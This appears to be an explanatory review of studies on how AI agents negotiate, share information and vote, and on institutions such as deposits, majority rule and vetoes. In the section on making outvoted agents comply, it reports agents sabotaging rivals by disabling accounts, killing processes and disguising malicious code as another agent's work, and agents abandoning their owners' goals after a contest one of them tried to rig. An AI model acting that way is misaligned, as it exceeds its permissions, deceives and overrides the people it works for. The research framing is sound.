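Better information can also lead agents to demand more. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models and scored each outcome from zero, for no deal, to one, for an equal division of the gains. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement 70 per cent of the time when told only whether a profitable deal existed, and 93 per cent when told each other's exact values. But the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94-to-6 split. With six messages, telling agents each other's exact values improved the overall result for seven models and worsened it for three.

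In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full information made sellers ask for more and most buyers offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realized 64 per cent of the possible gains when they knew everyone's values and 95 per cent when they knew only how the values ranked. In a trading game, a mediator that received all the values and proposed an exchange for both agents to accept came close to the best possible result. Giving the values to a neutral proposer may therefore work better than giving them to the parties. Every deal needed both sides' consent, so the experiments do not compare decision rules.

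Agents can also fail to share facts they have no reason to hide. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and split the decisive evidence among the agents. After discussion, a majority of the group chose the better option 85 per cent of the time with the strongest model and 17 to 36 per cent of the time with the others. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A veto would help here only if the agent with the decisive fact realized that it mattered.

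### Making outvoted agents comply

When agents' goals conflict and no institution decides between them, they may fight. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, disabling accounts, killing competing processes and disguising malicious code as another agent's work. With two older models, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force.

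In several of these runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest and the losers gave up their assigned goals. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. These runs show that agents can accept defeat under a procedure they chose themselves. This is also a danger for their owners, who had not agreed to the contest.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, an outvoted country obeys if it has enough to gain from future votes. Agents that vote every few minutes should value those future votes, but only if they expect to take part in them. An owner can discard an agent after one betrayal and send another. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) therefore trace every agent to a human owner, who pays a deposit and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. To deter cheating, the expected loss must exceed the gain. If an agent could gain 10,000 dollars and the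 system caught half of all violations, the deposit would have to be more than 20,000 dollars.

Contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, can enforce some results without the loser's cooperation. They can do this with money they already hold, but they cannot make an agent do good work or stop it from attacking a server. Automatic enforcement would make majority rule easier to run, but it would also make it easier for a majority to expropriate a minority. A party that can fight or leave can refuse a deal worth less than its fallback payoff, but it loses that option once its assets are locked in a contract.

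### Proposed voting institutions

Ruan and Zhang also propose a legislature for agents that belong to different owners. Each agent has one vote, whatever its deposit or reputation, and at least 60 per cent must take part. Agents rank all the proposals, and the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes. Ruan and Zhang prefer full rankings because agents tend to agree too readily when they mark only some options, and because full rankings are harder to manipulate and can expose agents that vote as a bloc.

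With 100 agents, 60 voters and two options, 31 votes would be enough to bind everyone. An automatic check rejects plans that exceed their budget or break the constitution, but it does not test whether a plan leaves a participant below its fallback payoff. Ruan and Zhang concede that small blocs may escape detection. They describe an experiment with up to 1,000 agents but had not yet chosen its main model.

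Any rule based on headcount relies on parties being unable to multiply their votes, but an owner can copy an AI agent at will. Requiring a deposit for each agent makes extra votes more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, researchers at the bank Santander, tried to keep vetoes while avoiding deadlock. They had six language-model evaluators judge six technical proposals, all of which met the formal requirements. None of the proposals passed when each evaluator had a veto, while all six passed when the average score decided. They objected to averaging because enough support elsewhere can outweigh any concern, however serious.

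The evaluators then designed their own rule. It screened out proposals that any evaluator rated far below its favourite, lowered the level of support required over a fixed number of rounds, and counted an objection only if it identified a fault that others could check. Two proposals passed, and a third passed after the evaluators adjusted the settings. A well-founded objection could still block a proposal, because the objector had to withdraw it or acknowledge the answer to it. The researchers ran each rule only once, and the evaluators had no surplus to divide. In a negotiation, "this gives me too little" might be a good reason to refuse, even though it doesn't identify a technical fault.

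Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, defends unanimity on the moral ground that a decision should not bind anyone who has a stake in it and has not authorized it. In this view, majority thresholds depart from that principle. Farzulla weights votes by stake, but the weights make no difference under unanimity because every party with a stake has a veto. If three parties have stakes of 6, 3 and 1, a 90 per cent threshold lets the first two together overrule the third, but either of the first two can still block a decision.

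An agent would gain no influence by copying itself if votes were weighted by stake, because the copies would split its stake. But someone must decide who is affected and measure the stakes on a common scale, and Farzulla leaves both tasks to whoever applies the rule. Parties would have as much reason to exaggerate their stakes as to exaggerate their fallback payoffs.
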